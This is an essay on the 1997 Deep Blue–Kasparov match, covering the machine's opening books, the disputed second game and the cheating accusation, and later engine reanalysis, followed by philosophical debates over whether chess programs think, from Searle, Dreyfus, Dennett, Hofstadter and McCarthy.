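Deep Blue hardly needed to search during the first moves of a game. Benjamin and other grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. This was backed by an "extended book", which the machine compiled from 700,000 grandmaster games. For every position in the first thirty or so moves of those games, the extended book gave each move a bonus or a penalty based on how often, how recently and how successfully grandmasters had played it, how strong those players were, and what annotators had thought of it. The largest bonus was half a pawn. The program added the bonus or penalty to the move's score and then searched as usual, so it could still reject a popular move. When the bonus was unusually large, it played the move without searching.

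In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the hand-made book and the next eight from the extended book. It searched for its eighteenth and nineteenth moves, with small bonuses for both. Kasparov then played the first move that was in none of the 700,000 games. By that point Deep Blue had reached a comfortable position almost entirely on the experience of human players. For the endgame, it had tablebases covering every position with five or fewer pieces.

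### New York, May 1997

The rematch took place in Manhattan from 3 to 11 May 1997. IBM organised and paid for it, offering $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six.

| Game | White | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | Deep Blue weakened its king's position, then exchanged queens into a lost ending |
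| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov, outplayed throughout, resigned in a position he might have drawn |
| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | Kasparov gave up a pawn for a better position but never came close to winning |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | Kasparov, short of time, chose an ending that Deep Blue managed to hold |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | Kasparov had the better ending but missed the strongest move |
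| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov went wrong on his seventh move and resigned after 19 |

Deep Blue won the match by 3½ to 2½. The last game is weak evidence of either player's strength. Kasparov chose an opening he rarely played, and Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought he had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. They judged from the horror on his face that this was not a deep plan.

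The match had already turned in the second game. Kasparov had followed the conventional wisdom about playing computers, which was to keep the position blocked, avoid early fights and let the machine play aimlessly. He writes that this worked perfectly in game 1 and never again. In game 2 he got the blocked position he wanted, but Deep Blue slowly squeezed him. On its twenty-sixth move it opened a second front on the other side of the board. Nunn called the idea stunning from a computer, and none of the home programs he tried found it at tournament speed.

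Ten moves later Kasparov offered a pawn. Deep Blue's queen could have gone deep into his position and taken material, but this would have freed his pieces. Programs of the time were known for taking material whenever they could, and Nunn found that most of them, including Fritz, immediately went for the pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved its bishop to a central square, where it blocked Kasparov's only chance of activity. He resigned eight moves later. The next day his team told him that people on the internet had found a way to save the game. Kasparov, playing Black, could have drawn by perpetual check, using his queen to check the white king repeatedly.

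### The accusation

After the third game, Kasparov suggested that human players might have been making moves for the machine. He reasoned that only the best players in the world could find the quiet bishop move, and that a program capable of finding it could not have overlooked an easy draw at the end.

Schaeffer and Plaat, who both worked on game-playing programs, saw nothing mysterious in Deep Blue's play. It had first rated the queen raid best, but its score for that line fell as the search went deeper. The program spent about 15 minutes on the move instead of the usual three, until it found that the bishop move kept the extra material without giving Kasparov any counterplay. All of this was within the depth it could search, but the perpetual check was a few ply beyond it. A person who sees the subtler point will usually see the simpler one too, whereas what a search program misses depends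 on how many ply away it is. They also pointed out that Kasparov had missed the easy draw himself.

Nobody has produced direct evidence of human help, and the indirect evidence favours IBM. In a reply to readers of *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015), Benjamin said the logs show that each move Deep Blue played was its preferred line just beforehand. Silver gave the disputed position to three leading engines of 2015, and all three chose the pawn exchange. One, Komodo 8, also found that the queen raid would have won, provided White followed it with the same bishop move. Deep Blue therefore had more than one good continuation, and its choice was less extraordinary than it seemed to Kasparov.

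One of those readers objected that engines of 2015 are far better than those of 1997, so their agreement cannot show that Deep Blue could find the move. Others noted that IBM could have altered a log before printing it. Defenders ask which grandmaster could have out-thought Kasparov at his peak, but a weaker player could have helped just by choosing between the candidate moves on the machine's screen. These objections are fair, and because of them the logs cannot prove that Deep Blue played without human help. However, they give no reason to think that anybody intervened.

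IBM handled Kasparov's request for printouts badly. The team refused it during the match, and Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, reports Benjamin's reason, that nobody expects a human player to reveal his analysis halfway through a match. Hoekenga says IBM handed over printouts the day after the match. Two weeks later Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he still did not have the complete set, and complained that the logs showed which lines the machine had considered but not why it chose one. The program had no reason for a move beyond the score at the end of a line. IBM put the full logs on its website in 2000, after it had taken the machine apart. A public rerun of the disputed moves might have settled more, though not everything. Campbell and colleagues note that the parallel search did not run the same way twice, because small differences in timing changed which processor did what.

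The team did openly intervene in one way, by changing the weights in Deep Blue's evaluation function between games, which the rules allowed. This meant that a group of grandmasters and engineers could adjust Kasparov's opponent overnight.

### The random move

Deep Blue was losing at the end of game 1 and could have prolonged the game, but its forty-fourth move put a rook on a useless square and Kasparov won at once. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio piece by Foo (2014), Campbell explained that the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game when, at the last second, a bug made it play a random one. According to Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*, quoted in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the same bug had already cost a smaller version of the machine a pawn in a training game, and Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed it that night.

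Campbell's theory is that the move unsettled Kasparov. Kasparov's team stayed up looking for the logic in it, found none, and perhaps credited the machine with more depth than it had, which would help explain why Kasparov resigned the next game too early. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called this ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. Greengard himself said the shock came in game 2, when Deep Blue avoided the traps that Kasparov knew computers fell into. Deep Blue then made a blunder that allowed a draw, but Kasparov did not look for it because he assumed that a machine playing that well would never have allowed one.

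The random move came at the end of game 1, which Kasparov won. The move he thought too human, which led to the cheating charge, came in game 2, after Hoane had fixed the bug. Later retellings have confused the two episodes, and *Time* wrongly suggests that the random move may have been the one behind the charge.

### How good was the chess?

In 2014 and 2015 Albert Silver, an editor at the chess software company ChessBase, went through the six games with Komodo 8, then one of the best engines, and compared its choices with Nunn's notes and Deep Blue's logs. He checked some twenty positions, most of them for a few minutes, and the articles also advertise the engine, but his analysis is far more reliable than opinions from 1997.

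The chess engine Komodo confirmed several of Deep Blue's errors. In game 1, a pawn advance that Nunn had treated as a desperate but useful try lost Deep Blue the equivalent of about three quarters of a pawn. It then lost the ending after a queen exchange that Komodo would have avoided within four seconds. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) shows that the worst mistake was the last move of game 2. Deep Blue searched it for over three minutes and scored its own position at +1.62, while Komodo calculated in about a second that the advantage had shrunk to 0.40. It is less certain than most accounts suggest that Black could have drawn. One reader reported that a deeper Komodo search found a way for White to escape the checks and keep an extra pawn.

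Other moves that had looked foolish were better than they seemed. In game 4, Deep Blue pushed the pawns in front of its own king. Nunn called one of these moves very ugly, but Komodo would have played it too. Nunn had also believed Kasparov missed a win late in that game, but Silver found that Komodo could defend the position with a rook move. Deep Blue's log shows that it had predicted Kasparov's winning attempt and had calculated the same rook move in reply. In game 3, Komodo found no serious mistake by either player.

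Kasparov had the most to regret in Game 5. He had a clearly better ending, but on move 44 he retreated his knight when, according to the engine Komodo, a rook check would have won. The extra half point would have given him the lead going into the last game.

Silver concluded that Kasparov was still the better player, though no longer by a wide margin. Schaeffer and Plaat had thought the same in 1997, when they wrote that he played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. The match score can't settle the question, because a score over six games has a standard error of 0.2 points per game, so the result is compatible with either player being much stronger. By the formula for expected scores, Deep Blue's 3½ out of 6 puts it about 60 rating points above Kasparov. Hsu arrived at a rating of about 2875 for the machine, but added that nobody should take it too seriously.

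More games would have helped in judging the full 1997 machine, which played only six, all against Kasparov. That autumn he challenged IBM to a ten-game, winner-take-all match with an independent organiser and access to the logs of ten practice games. According to Benjamin, the match never happened because IBM had nothing to gain from it and wanted the expensive computer for other work.

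## The view that a chess program does not understand or think

After Deep Blue's first match with Kasparov, in February 1996, a *New York Times* reporter asked several scientists and philosophers whether the machine was thinking. Herbert Simon thought it was. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the idea was absurd. According to *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, The Spokesman-Review's reprint of the report, Searle said that building machines that play chess better than people matters no more than building pocket calculators that add better. He held that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move or whether its wife was bored by the length of the games.

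Nobody credits a calculator with intelligence for beating mathematicians at sums, so beating people at a task is not enough to show intelligence. But a calculator follows a procedure that gives the right answer every time, apart from rounding, and nobody has such a procedure for chess that a computer could finish. Deep Blue had to estimate which positions were good and choose which lines to search more deeply. Simon counted this selectivity, which a calculator lacks, as thinking. If Searle's claim about consciousness is true, the program's method doesn't matter, but he only asserted the claim in the interview. Anyone who uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems will reject it.

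### The chess room

Searle's best-known argument is about understanding. In 1980 he asked readers to imagine a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions. The person follows the instructions and passes out answers that could have come from a native speaker, but still understands no Chinese.

In April 1999 Searle adapted this "Chinese room" to chess in "I Married a Computer", an article in The New York Review of Books. He was reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that computers would soon far exceed human intelligence. In Searle's version, a man who cannot play chess sits in a room and receives symbols that mean nothing to him. He looks up what to do in a rule book and passes back more symbols. The symbols stand for chess positions and moves, and because the rule book is good,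 he wins. The people outside conclude that he is a good player, but he does not know that he is playing a game.

Turing did something close to the man's job in 1952, when he worked out his program's moves on paper, although he knew what they meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the operator of such a "paper machine" need not know how to play chess, or that the symbols have anything to do with the game.

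Searle's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The man runs the chess program and does not understand chess.
2. A computer that runs the same program gains nothing from running it that the man lacks.
3. Therefore, no computer understands chess merely by running a chess program.

The word "merely" limits the conclusion. Searle regarded the brain as a biological machine and saw no objection in principle to building a conscious artificial brain, provided it duplicated the biological brain's power to cause consciousness. He also accepted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power, so a stronger engine is not evidence against his view.

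The second premise rests on Searle's claim that a symbol's form alone does not determine what it stands for. A program handles symbols by their form. Searle wrote that Deep Blue's symbols could just as well have represented baseball plays or dance steps.

Chess is an awkward example for Searle's claim that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. The Chinese word for rain refers to something outside the language, and nobody could learn what rain is just by manipulating words. But a knight is whatever moves as a knight moves. Shannon represented it as a number, and the game was still chess. Baseball plays that obeyed every rule of chess would also be chess, under different names. A defender of engines can therefore argue that a program that handles the knight correctly in every position misses little of what a knight is. Searle could respond that the man in the room also handles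 it correctly, without knowing that he has an opponent or that there is anything to win.

### Simulation and ascribed intelligence

Searle thought Kurzweil had confused simulating a process with duplicating it. He argued that a computer model of the brain processes that cause consciousness is not itself conscious, just as a perfect computer model of the stomach will not digest a pizza.

The comparison suits consciousness better than chess. The pizza stays undigested, but Deep Blue's moves were real moves, and Kasparov lost a match to them. Searle's objection was to what went on inside. Kasparov was consciously studying a position, planning and perhaps remembering earlier games, and nothing remotely like that happened in the machine. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that the two were so different. In a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2007), he called Kasparov's brain "a massively parallel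 search engine".)

Searle's deeper complaint was that people use the word "intelligence" in two senses. Some features of the world, such as mass or the chemistry of a piece of paper, exist whatever anyone thinks about them. Others depend on observers, as when the paper is a dollar bill only because people treat it as one. Searle considered himself more intelligent than his dog in the observer-independent sense, because he had mental processes that the dog could not have. In his view, a chess machine has no mental life and so has no intelligence in that sense. In the observer-relative sense, it is more intelligent at chess than Kasparov, because it gets better results. Searle accepted this second use as a legitimate metaphor, so he could admit that Deep Blue won without conceding that it had intelligence in the first sense.

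He also wrote that the real contest was between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers. The team deserves the credit for the machine, but its members could not have found the machine's moves themselves.

### The systems reply

Kurzweil answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May 1999. He argued that the man in the room is only the central processing unit, a small part of a system that also includes the program and his notes, and that the understanding is spread across the whole system. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Philosophers call this the systems reply.

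The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same reply in his own letter to the editor, *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (1999). He estimated that a person would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work, and billions of scratch notes, to produce each second of intelligent conversation. Any understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, not in the usual places in the person's brain.

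Running Deep Blue by hand would take even longer. At Hsu's figure of up to 40,000 instructions per position, a person carrying out one instruction a second without sleep could need about 29 million years to reproduce a single three-minute search. The story of a man with a rule book leaves out how long the work would take, which is a reason to be wary of the feeling that nothing in the room could understand chess.

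Searle replied that he had never claimed a person could finish the job. He argued that the man does not understand because he cannot get from the symbols to their meanings, and that if the man cannot do this, neither can the whole computer. In 1980 Searle had also answered the systems reply by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The man is then the entire system, and Searle held that he still understands nothing.

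Kurzweil's argument about neurons answers the first of these points well, because it shows that a whole can understand what none of its parts does. The example of the memorising man is harder to dismiss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether someone who had memorised Turing's program, and ran it silently, would know how to play chess, "albeit with an odd phenomenology". This person would play legal chess and sincerely deny knowing the game, and it is not obvious whether the play or the denial should count for more.

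Even if the systems reply succeeds, it shows only that a whole system might understand chess, not that Deep Blue did. Kurzweil protested that he had brought up Deep Blue to contrast human and machine approaches. Searle responded by quoting a passage in which Kurzweil suggested that Deep Blue had been thinking through the implications of each move, while Kasparov had little time to think.

Moravec went further and tried to explain how ascribed intelligence could become intrinsic. People ascribe beliefs and feelings to one another. A system that can do this can also ascribe them to itself, without any outside observer, and Moravec thought this self-ascription gives a mind its inner life. If a pattern can be a mind under some interpretation, however, then so can the moving particles of a rock. Moravec accepted this but added that such interpretations are too complex for anyone to use. His proposal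 would not make Deep Blue's intelligence intrinsic, because Deep Blue had no model of itself and ascribed no beliefs to anybody.

### How much depends on consciousness

Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, but he later restated its conclusion in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument does not directly support this change, and that someone could hold that running a program creates understanding but not consciousness.

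For anyone who accepts that understanding can exist without awareness, Searle's 1996 remarks carry little weight. His comparison with digestion loses most of its force, as does his claim that machines have no intrinsic intelligence because they have no mental life. The chess room also proves much less, because the evidence that the man in the room does not understand chess is that he is not aware of understanding it. This holds even though Searle insisted, in his answer to Kurzweil, that shuffling symbols does not amount to thought content, "conscious or unconscious". Searle can still claim that the form of a symbol cannot settle its meaning, but the example of the knight shows why that claim is weaker for chess than for language.

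### Seeing what matters on the board

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley from 1968, criticised chess programs on different grounds. He asked how skilled people play and whether a program could do the same. His argument is about abilities, so it does not assume that intelligence requires consciousness, and a program's results at the board can count against it.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) started from the record of a player thinking aloud. The player notices an undefended enemy rook, and only then works through moves that might win it. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and granted that computers can do it. He called the noticing "zeroing in" and argued that it must be a different process.

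Dreyfus reasoned that because players consider fewer than a hundred positions per move, the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. He also doubted that the player had done this unconsciously. If unconscious counting is fast and accurate, it should continue until the best move comes to mind, and if it is not, there is no point in switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. He concluded that cues from all over the board, which the player never examines one by one, make part of the position look promising or dangerous. He compared this to seeing a familiar house, whose front looks thicker than a facade to someone who knows what lies behind it.

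Dreyfus's undefended rook is a poor example, because a machine can easily find an undefended piece. Belle's circuits did something similar in a single step. Dreyfus also left out the possibility that players unconsciously use some fast, mechanical process other than counting out moves, such as matching the position against stored patterns. His argument is stronger for vaguer impressions, such as a sense that the opponent "looks weak over here", for which nobody had a rule.

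Dreyfus also argued that evaluating a position involves circular judgments. To judge whether a piece is in danger, a program has to consider factors such as what attacks and defends it, whether a capture would expose a king, and who is ahead. Some of these factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger, so the program must either ignore the connections and play crudely, or follow them and get stuck in a loop. He thought people avoid this problem because they make their idea of danger only as precise as each decision requires.

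Successful programs used crude evaluation scores and corrected them with search. An evaluation function may misjudge a pinned rook, but a search that reaches the rook's capture three ply later corrects the error. The program also doesn't get stuck in a loop, because the search stops at a set depth. Dreyfus was right that the scores would be crude, but he wrongly expected them to keep the play crude.

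### What Dreyfus predicted, and the game he lost

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that only two years remained for a program to become world champion, as Simon had forecast. Dreyfus's description of the programs of the time was fair. The one by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

Two years later Dreyfus played Mac Hack Six at MIT. He had White and lost in 37 moves, according to the game list in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Simon, quoted by Chess Programming Wiki, called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". The chess coach who analysed the moves in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) considered Dreyfus a beginner. One game against a beginner is weak evidence about the program and no evidence about how masters see a position.

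A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with Dreyfus's 1965 sentence as its only comment. Dreyfus complained that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT who says he arranged the game, asked in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

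The rest of the 1965 report supports Papert. It sorts intelligent activities into four areas and puts chess in one that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent". Significant progress in that area would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. But Dreyfus treated chess as a formal game that was in principle computable, so he did not claim that no computer could ever play it well. Some retellings are wrong, such as the claim on the anthropology blog CASTAC that he believed a computer could not beat even a child, which may be a garbled version of the 1960 game.

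Papert also answered the arguments themselves. He wrote that how it feels to play chess does not show how a machine must work to get the same result, or even reveal much about the brain. When he looked at a clear blue sky, for example, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. He also attacked Dreyfus's distinction between checkers, which Dreyfus considered programmable, and chess. Checkers has about 7 legal moves per position and chess about 30, so the difference is one of quantity. By those figures, searching eight ply in chess takes about as much effort as searching fourteen in checkers. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do, which turned out to be the question that mattered most for chess.

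### The argument with Dennett

On 12 May 1997, the day after Kasparov lost the rematch, Dreyfus and Dennett discussed it on the American television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Dreyfus said everybody had known computers would eventually win, although Marsland had been less sure on the 1984 panel. Dreyfus argued that chess is cut off from the rest of life and that its rules fix every possibility, so a fast enough machine can win by meaningless calculation. Everyday life has no such list of possibilities, he argued, and people can deal with it because they have bodies, goals and emotions.

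In a later paper, Dreyfus explained why he thought this gap was so hard to close. To pick out the relevant facts, a program has to recognise what kind of situation it is in, but it cannot do that without already knowing which facts are relevant. Programmers of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the problem by choosing artificial situations in which they had fixed the possibly relevant features beforehand, as the rules do in chess.

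Dennett accused Dreyfus of moving the goalposts, saying that thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus denied it, and to judge by the 1965 report both were exaggerating. Dennett made a better point about intuition, which he thought was only a name people use when they don't know how something is done. If nobody had known how Deep Blue worked, he argued, its intuition would have impressed everyone. This undermines any argument based on how a master's insight feels, but it does not show that masters and engines choose moves in the same way.

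Dennett and Dreyfus also disagreed over whether Deep Blue could try to trick Kasparov. Dennett said it certainly could, while Dreyfus saw only brute force. The way Deep Blue searched supports Dreyfus on this point. It used minimax, which evaluates each move as if the opponent will find the best reply, so its moves could trap Kasparov, but it did not choose them in the hope that he would make a mistake.

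Dreyfus and Dennett agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Dreyfus accepted that performance in the everyday world is what counts. Dennett called chess programming an offshoot of the most interesting work in AI and agreed that real intelligence needs a body. He was working at MIT on a humanoid robot, Cog, and challenged Dreyfus to name something it would never do. Dreyfus answered that Cog would never understand natural language if it worked by symbolic rules, but he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons could not be intelligent.

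In 1965 he had expected digital computers to fall short, so his claim had narrowed. The narrower claim has held up better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by 2022 language models could write college-level essays and pass professional exams. These models run on digital computers, but they are neural networks trained on text, not sets of hand-written rules. Searle would not have accepted the exception for neural networks. He argued in 1999 that they add no computational power, because a machine that shuffles symbols can carry out any computation they can.

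## The view that chess turned out not to need intelligence

Searle never accepted that winning at chess would show a machine to be intelligent, so Deep Blue's victory did not require him to change his view. Many other people had assumed that only an intelligent machine could play champion chess, but the machine that won in 1997 seemed to have no intelligence at all. According to Real Life's *Computer Moves*, many people felt the victory showed that chess did not require intelligence, rather than that the machine was intelligent.

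Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, is the clearest case of someone changing his mind in this way. In 1979 he wrote what a champion chess program would have to be like, and in 1996 he took it back.

### The program that would rather talk about poetry

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a mind could arise from mechanical rules, Hofstadter asks whether there will ever be chess programs that can beat anyone. His answer, reprinted in Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, is that programs might one day do so, but that they would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. One of them might turn down a game with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

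Hofstadter called this speculation, but it was a forecast that could fail, because it implied that nobody would build a champion that could only play chess. He based the forecast on the book's view of chess as a creative activity, like composing music or writing, with no upper limit on quality.

Davis was writing after Kasparov won the 1996 match in Philadelphia, but already considered the forecast "thoroughly disproved" because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone. Deep Blue had no understanding of poetry and, in Davis's view, astonishingly little of chess. It could only produce the next move. It could not define checkmate or determine whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one, which is impossible because bishops move diagonally.

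These questions test whether a program can talk about chess, which Deep Blue was not built to do. Its move generator never put a bishop on the wrong colour, and its search detected checkmate whenever it reached one, but Deep Blue could not use these abilities for any other purpose. Davis thought Hofstadter was "profoundly right" about the ability to step outside a game and reason about it, which Kasparov had used to find the machine's weak points and win.

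Davis added that even if a later program overcame this advantage in chess, the essential point would remain, because a reasoner who can abstract can adapt to far more than chess. That is a fair claim about minds, but the match is poor evidence for it, because Kasparov's win counted in Hofstadter's favour while a loss would not have counted against him.

### Flying without flapping

Hofstadter gave up the forecast in February 1996, in the same newspaper report in which Simon and Searle disagreed about Deep Blue. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the reporter, and said he now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could get round deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings. According to The Spokesman-Review, ten years of progress in computing had persuaded him to rank chess below music and writing. He now found it cerebral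 and intellectual, but without the emotional depth of music.

The argument is short:

1. A program plays chess about as well as the world champion.
2. The program does not think.
3. Therefore, playing chess that well does not require thought.

The conclusion follows from the steps, so the argument depends on the second one, that Deep Blue did not think, which Simon denied. Hofstadter could not defend that step by saying that the program was mechanical, because he believed that the brain was mechanical too and that a computer could in principle match it. He could say that Deep Blue did nothing but play chess. He had tied champion chess to general intelligence in 1979, so by his own standard a champion without general intelligence did not think. Someone who never made that connection does not have this reason to accept the second step.

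The comparison with flight doesn't settle whether Deep Blue was thinking either. An aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Hofstadter meant that thinking is like flapping, and that Deep Blue played chess without it, but the comparison also fits the view that thinking is like flying and Deep Blue did it in a new way.

His conclusion also applies only to a player that can examine 100 million positions a second. Such a player can play champion chess without thought, but it doesn't follow that people play without thinking, or that a player who can examine only a few dozen positions could play that well without thinking.

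### What Hofstadter said next

By 2013 Douglas Hofstadter had a different complaint. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he told the journalist James Somers, in a profile excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013). He was interested in how people think, but hardly anyone else in the field seemed to be, and most researchers had set out to make machines perform by any means available. His objection holds even if Deep Blue did think in some way, because an intelligent program may show nothing about how Kasparov thinks.

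After language models arrived, Hofstadter told a podcast interviewer that computers had started reaching goals he had thought unreachable, according to the transcript in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023). He named Kasparov's defeat first, followed by Go, translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and poetry. In 1996 he had said that Deep Blue's win had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent, but by 2023 he saw it as the start of this series.

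In 1996 Douglas Hofstadter also said that it would be terrible if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level. When language models began to write poetry, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing, that something in GPT-4 seemed to merit the word "I", and that he was terrified. He had concluded that chess did not need thought, but he did not say the same of poetry. He thought the systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but he expected that to change very soon. He also wondered whether the human mind was less complex and mysterious than he had supposed when he wrote his books.

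In 1996, Deep Blue's play led Douglas Hofstadter to lower his opinion of chess but not of the mind. When language models surprised him in a similar way, he began in 2023 to lower his opinion of the mind. The difference makes sense if he cared about generality all along, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while language models can do many things.

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls taking from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the idea that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference, a system's ability to represent itself. Aaronson writes that today's models outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well enough defined to judge, though nobody had to build self-reference into them. Their ability to discuss themselves came as a by-product. Hofstadter was similarly surprised that deep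 thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

### Racing fruit flies

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought programmers had studied chess in the wrong way, but he did not object to chess as a subject.

His complaint starts from a remark by Alexander Kronrod, a Russian mathematician at the physics institute whose program won the telegraph match of 1966 and 1967. Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess, and said that chess was the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists breed drosophila, the fruit fly, because it is easy to keep and what they learn from it applies to other animals. Similarly, chess was supposed to be a simple case from which researchers could learn about thinking in general.

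In a draft paper dedicated to Kronrod's memory, McCarthy (1989) wrote that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become something like a sport and a business. He repeated the complaint in *AI as Sport* (1997), published in *Science* a few weeks after Kasparov's defeat. He compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

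McCarthy listed three things that human players do and that programs would need for problems harder than chess. One is looking only at promising moves. Early programs did this, and McCarthy granted that they improved when programmers dropped it. Another is applying what they learn from one position to similar ones. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar move had failed in a parallel position, but the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.

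Finally, people divide the board into parts, analyse each part somewhat separately and then consider how the parts affect one another. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but programs would be unable to search deeply. Arithmetic supports his claim about programs. Examining 3 million end positions allows an eight-ply search on an ordinary board with 35 legal moves. If the wide board offers four times as many moves, 140, the same number of end positions allows only a five-ply search.

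McCarthy thought all this showed how little anyone understood about intelligence. He estimated that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player. Counting positions gives a similar ratio, since the 23 billion positions in a three-minute search are about 500 million times the 44 that de Groot's master considered. But nobody knows how much unnoticed work a brain does on each position, so the ratio for total computing is a guess. McCarthy proposed admitting programs to tournaments only under severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on identical machines, which would force programmers to rely on better reasoning instead of speed.

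McCarthy's three predictions about harder problems have had mixed success. Engines became selective again. But he also wrote that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary" for Go, and the programs that later beat the best Go players had no explicit procedure for it. They relied on trained neural networks, which may have learned something equivalent.

Ensmenger took the fruit-fly comparison more seriously than most people who used it. Historians of genetics had shown that the choice of the fly steered the field towards heredity and away from embryology, and Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess steered AI similarly. Chess came with ratings, tournaments, a standard notation and a large stock of recorded games, so researchers could show steady progress when people working on language or reasoning could not. Genetics eventually got new theory from the fly by bringing wild varieties into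 the laboratory and taking the research outside it, but Ensmenger writes that computer chess "had no such second act".

The argument works better for computer chess than for AI as a whole. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers lost interest in chess during the 1970s, as brute-force programs took over. McCarthy tells a story from the same decade about an official at DARPA, the American military's research agency, who learned that a student's program for finding checkmates had contributed to pattern recognition. The official didn't object, but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support. Chess can't have distracted the field very much if researchers were abandoning it and funders found it embarrassing. Ensmenger was also writing before AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and is arguably the later contribution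 to AI that chess had seemed to lack.

### Kasparov and the alarm clock

Kasparov made a forecast much like Hofstadter's after beating Deep Thought in 1989. He said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. "That's impossible," he added, according to Hoekenga.

By 1996 Kasparov was less sure. He went into the Philadelphia match hoping to "help defend our dignity", and afterwards said he had sensed signs of artificial intelligence in a machine for the first time. His computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, said that somewhere deep in the search "mere tactics are translating into strategy". After the second game of the 1997 match, when Deep Blue declined to go after his pawns, Kasparov wrote that it had shown "a very human sense of danger" (quoted in Nautilus, *Why the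 Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*).

In The New York Review of Books in 2010, Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was only as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock. He called it a mistake to treat excellence at chess as a sign of general intelligence. He also regretted that programmers had given up trying to build a machine that played by thinking like a person, and instead kept producing faster versions of ideas from the 1960s and 1970s.

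Kasparov's change of mind was partly reasonable, since a deeper search explained the bishop move that had struck him as human. But the comparison to an alarm clock goes too far in the other direction. An alarm clock rings when its owner sets it to, whereas nobody at IBM chose the bishop move or could have told him it was coming.

### What the public argued about

*Newsweek* put the 1997 match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". In *Why the Deep Blues?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes an outpouring of public angst over whether human beings were still special. The journalist Robert Wright had already made fun of this worry in *Time*, pointing out in *Can Machines Think?* (1996) that if human dignity depended on mastery of chess, most people had lost theirs long ago.

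The columnist Charles Krauthammer was frightened more by Deep Blue's quiet second game than by the result. In *Be Afraid* (1997), he described brute force as plain calculation and the opposite of artificial intelligence. Yet grandmasters watching the game said they would have taken the machine for a great human player. Krauthammer concluded that Deep Blue had passed the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by their answers alone, though he conceded this was only for chess.

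The evidence for this is thin, because the grandmasters knew which side was the machine and nobody asked them to judge unlabelled games. The test that Turing proposed also lets the judge ask about anything. Krauthammer's better argument drew on a remark by Hoane, Deep Blue's programmer, that the team had made no effort to imitate human thought. Krauthammer reasoned that if pure calculation had produced humanlike play by accident, then perhaps enough calculation turns into intuition, as must have happened when evolution enlarged the brain. Hofstadter had concluded from the same kind of machine that chess needed no intuition.

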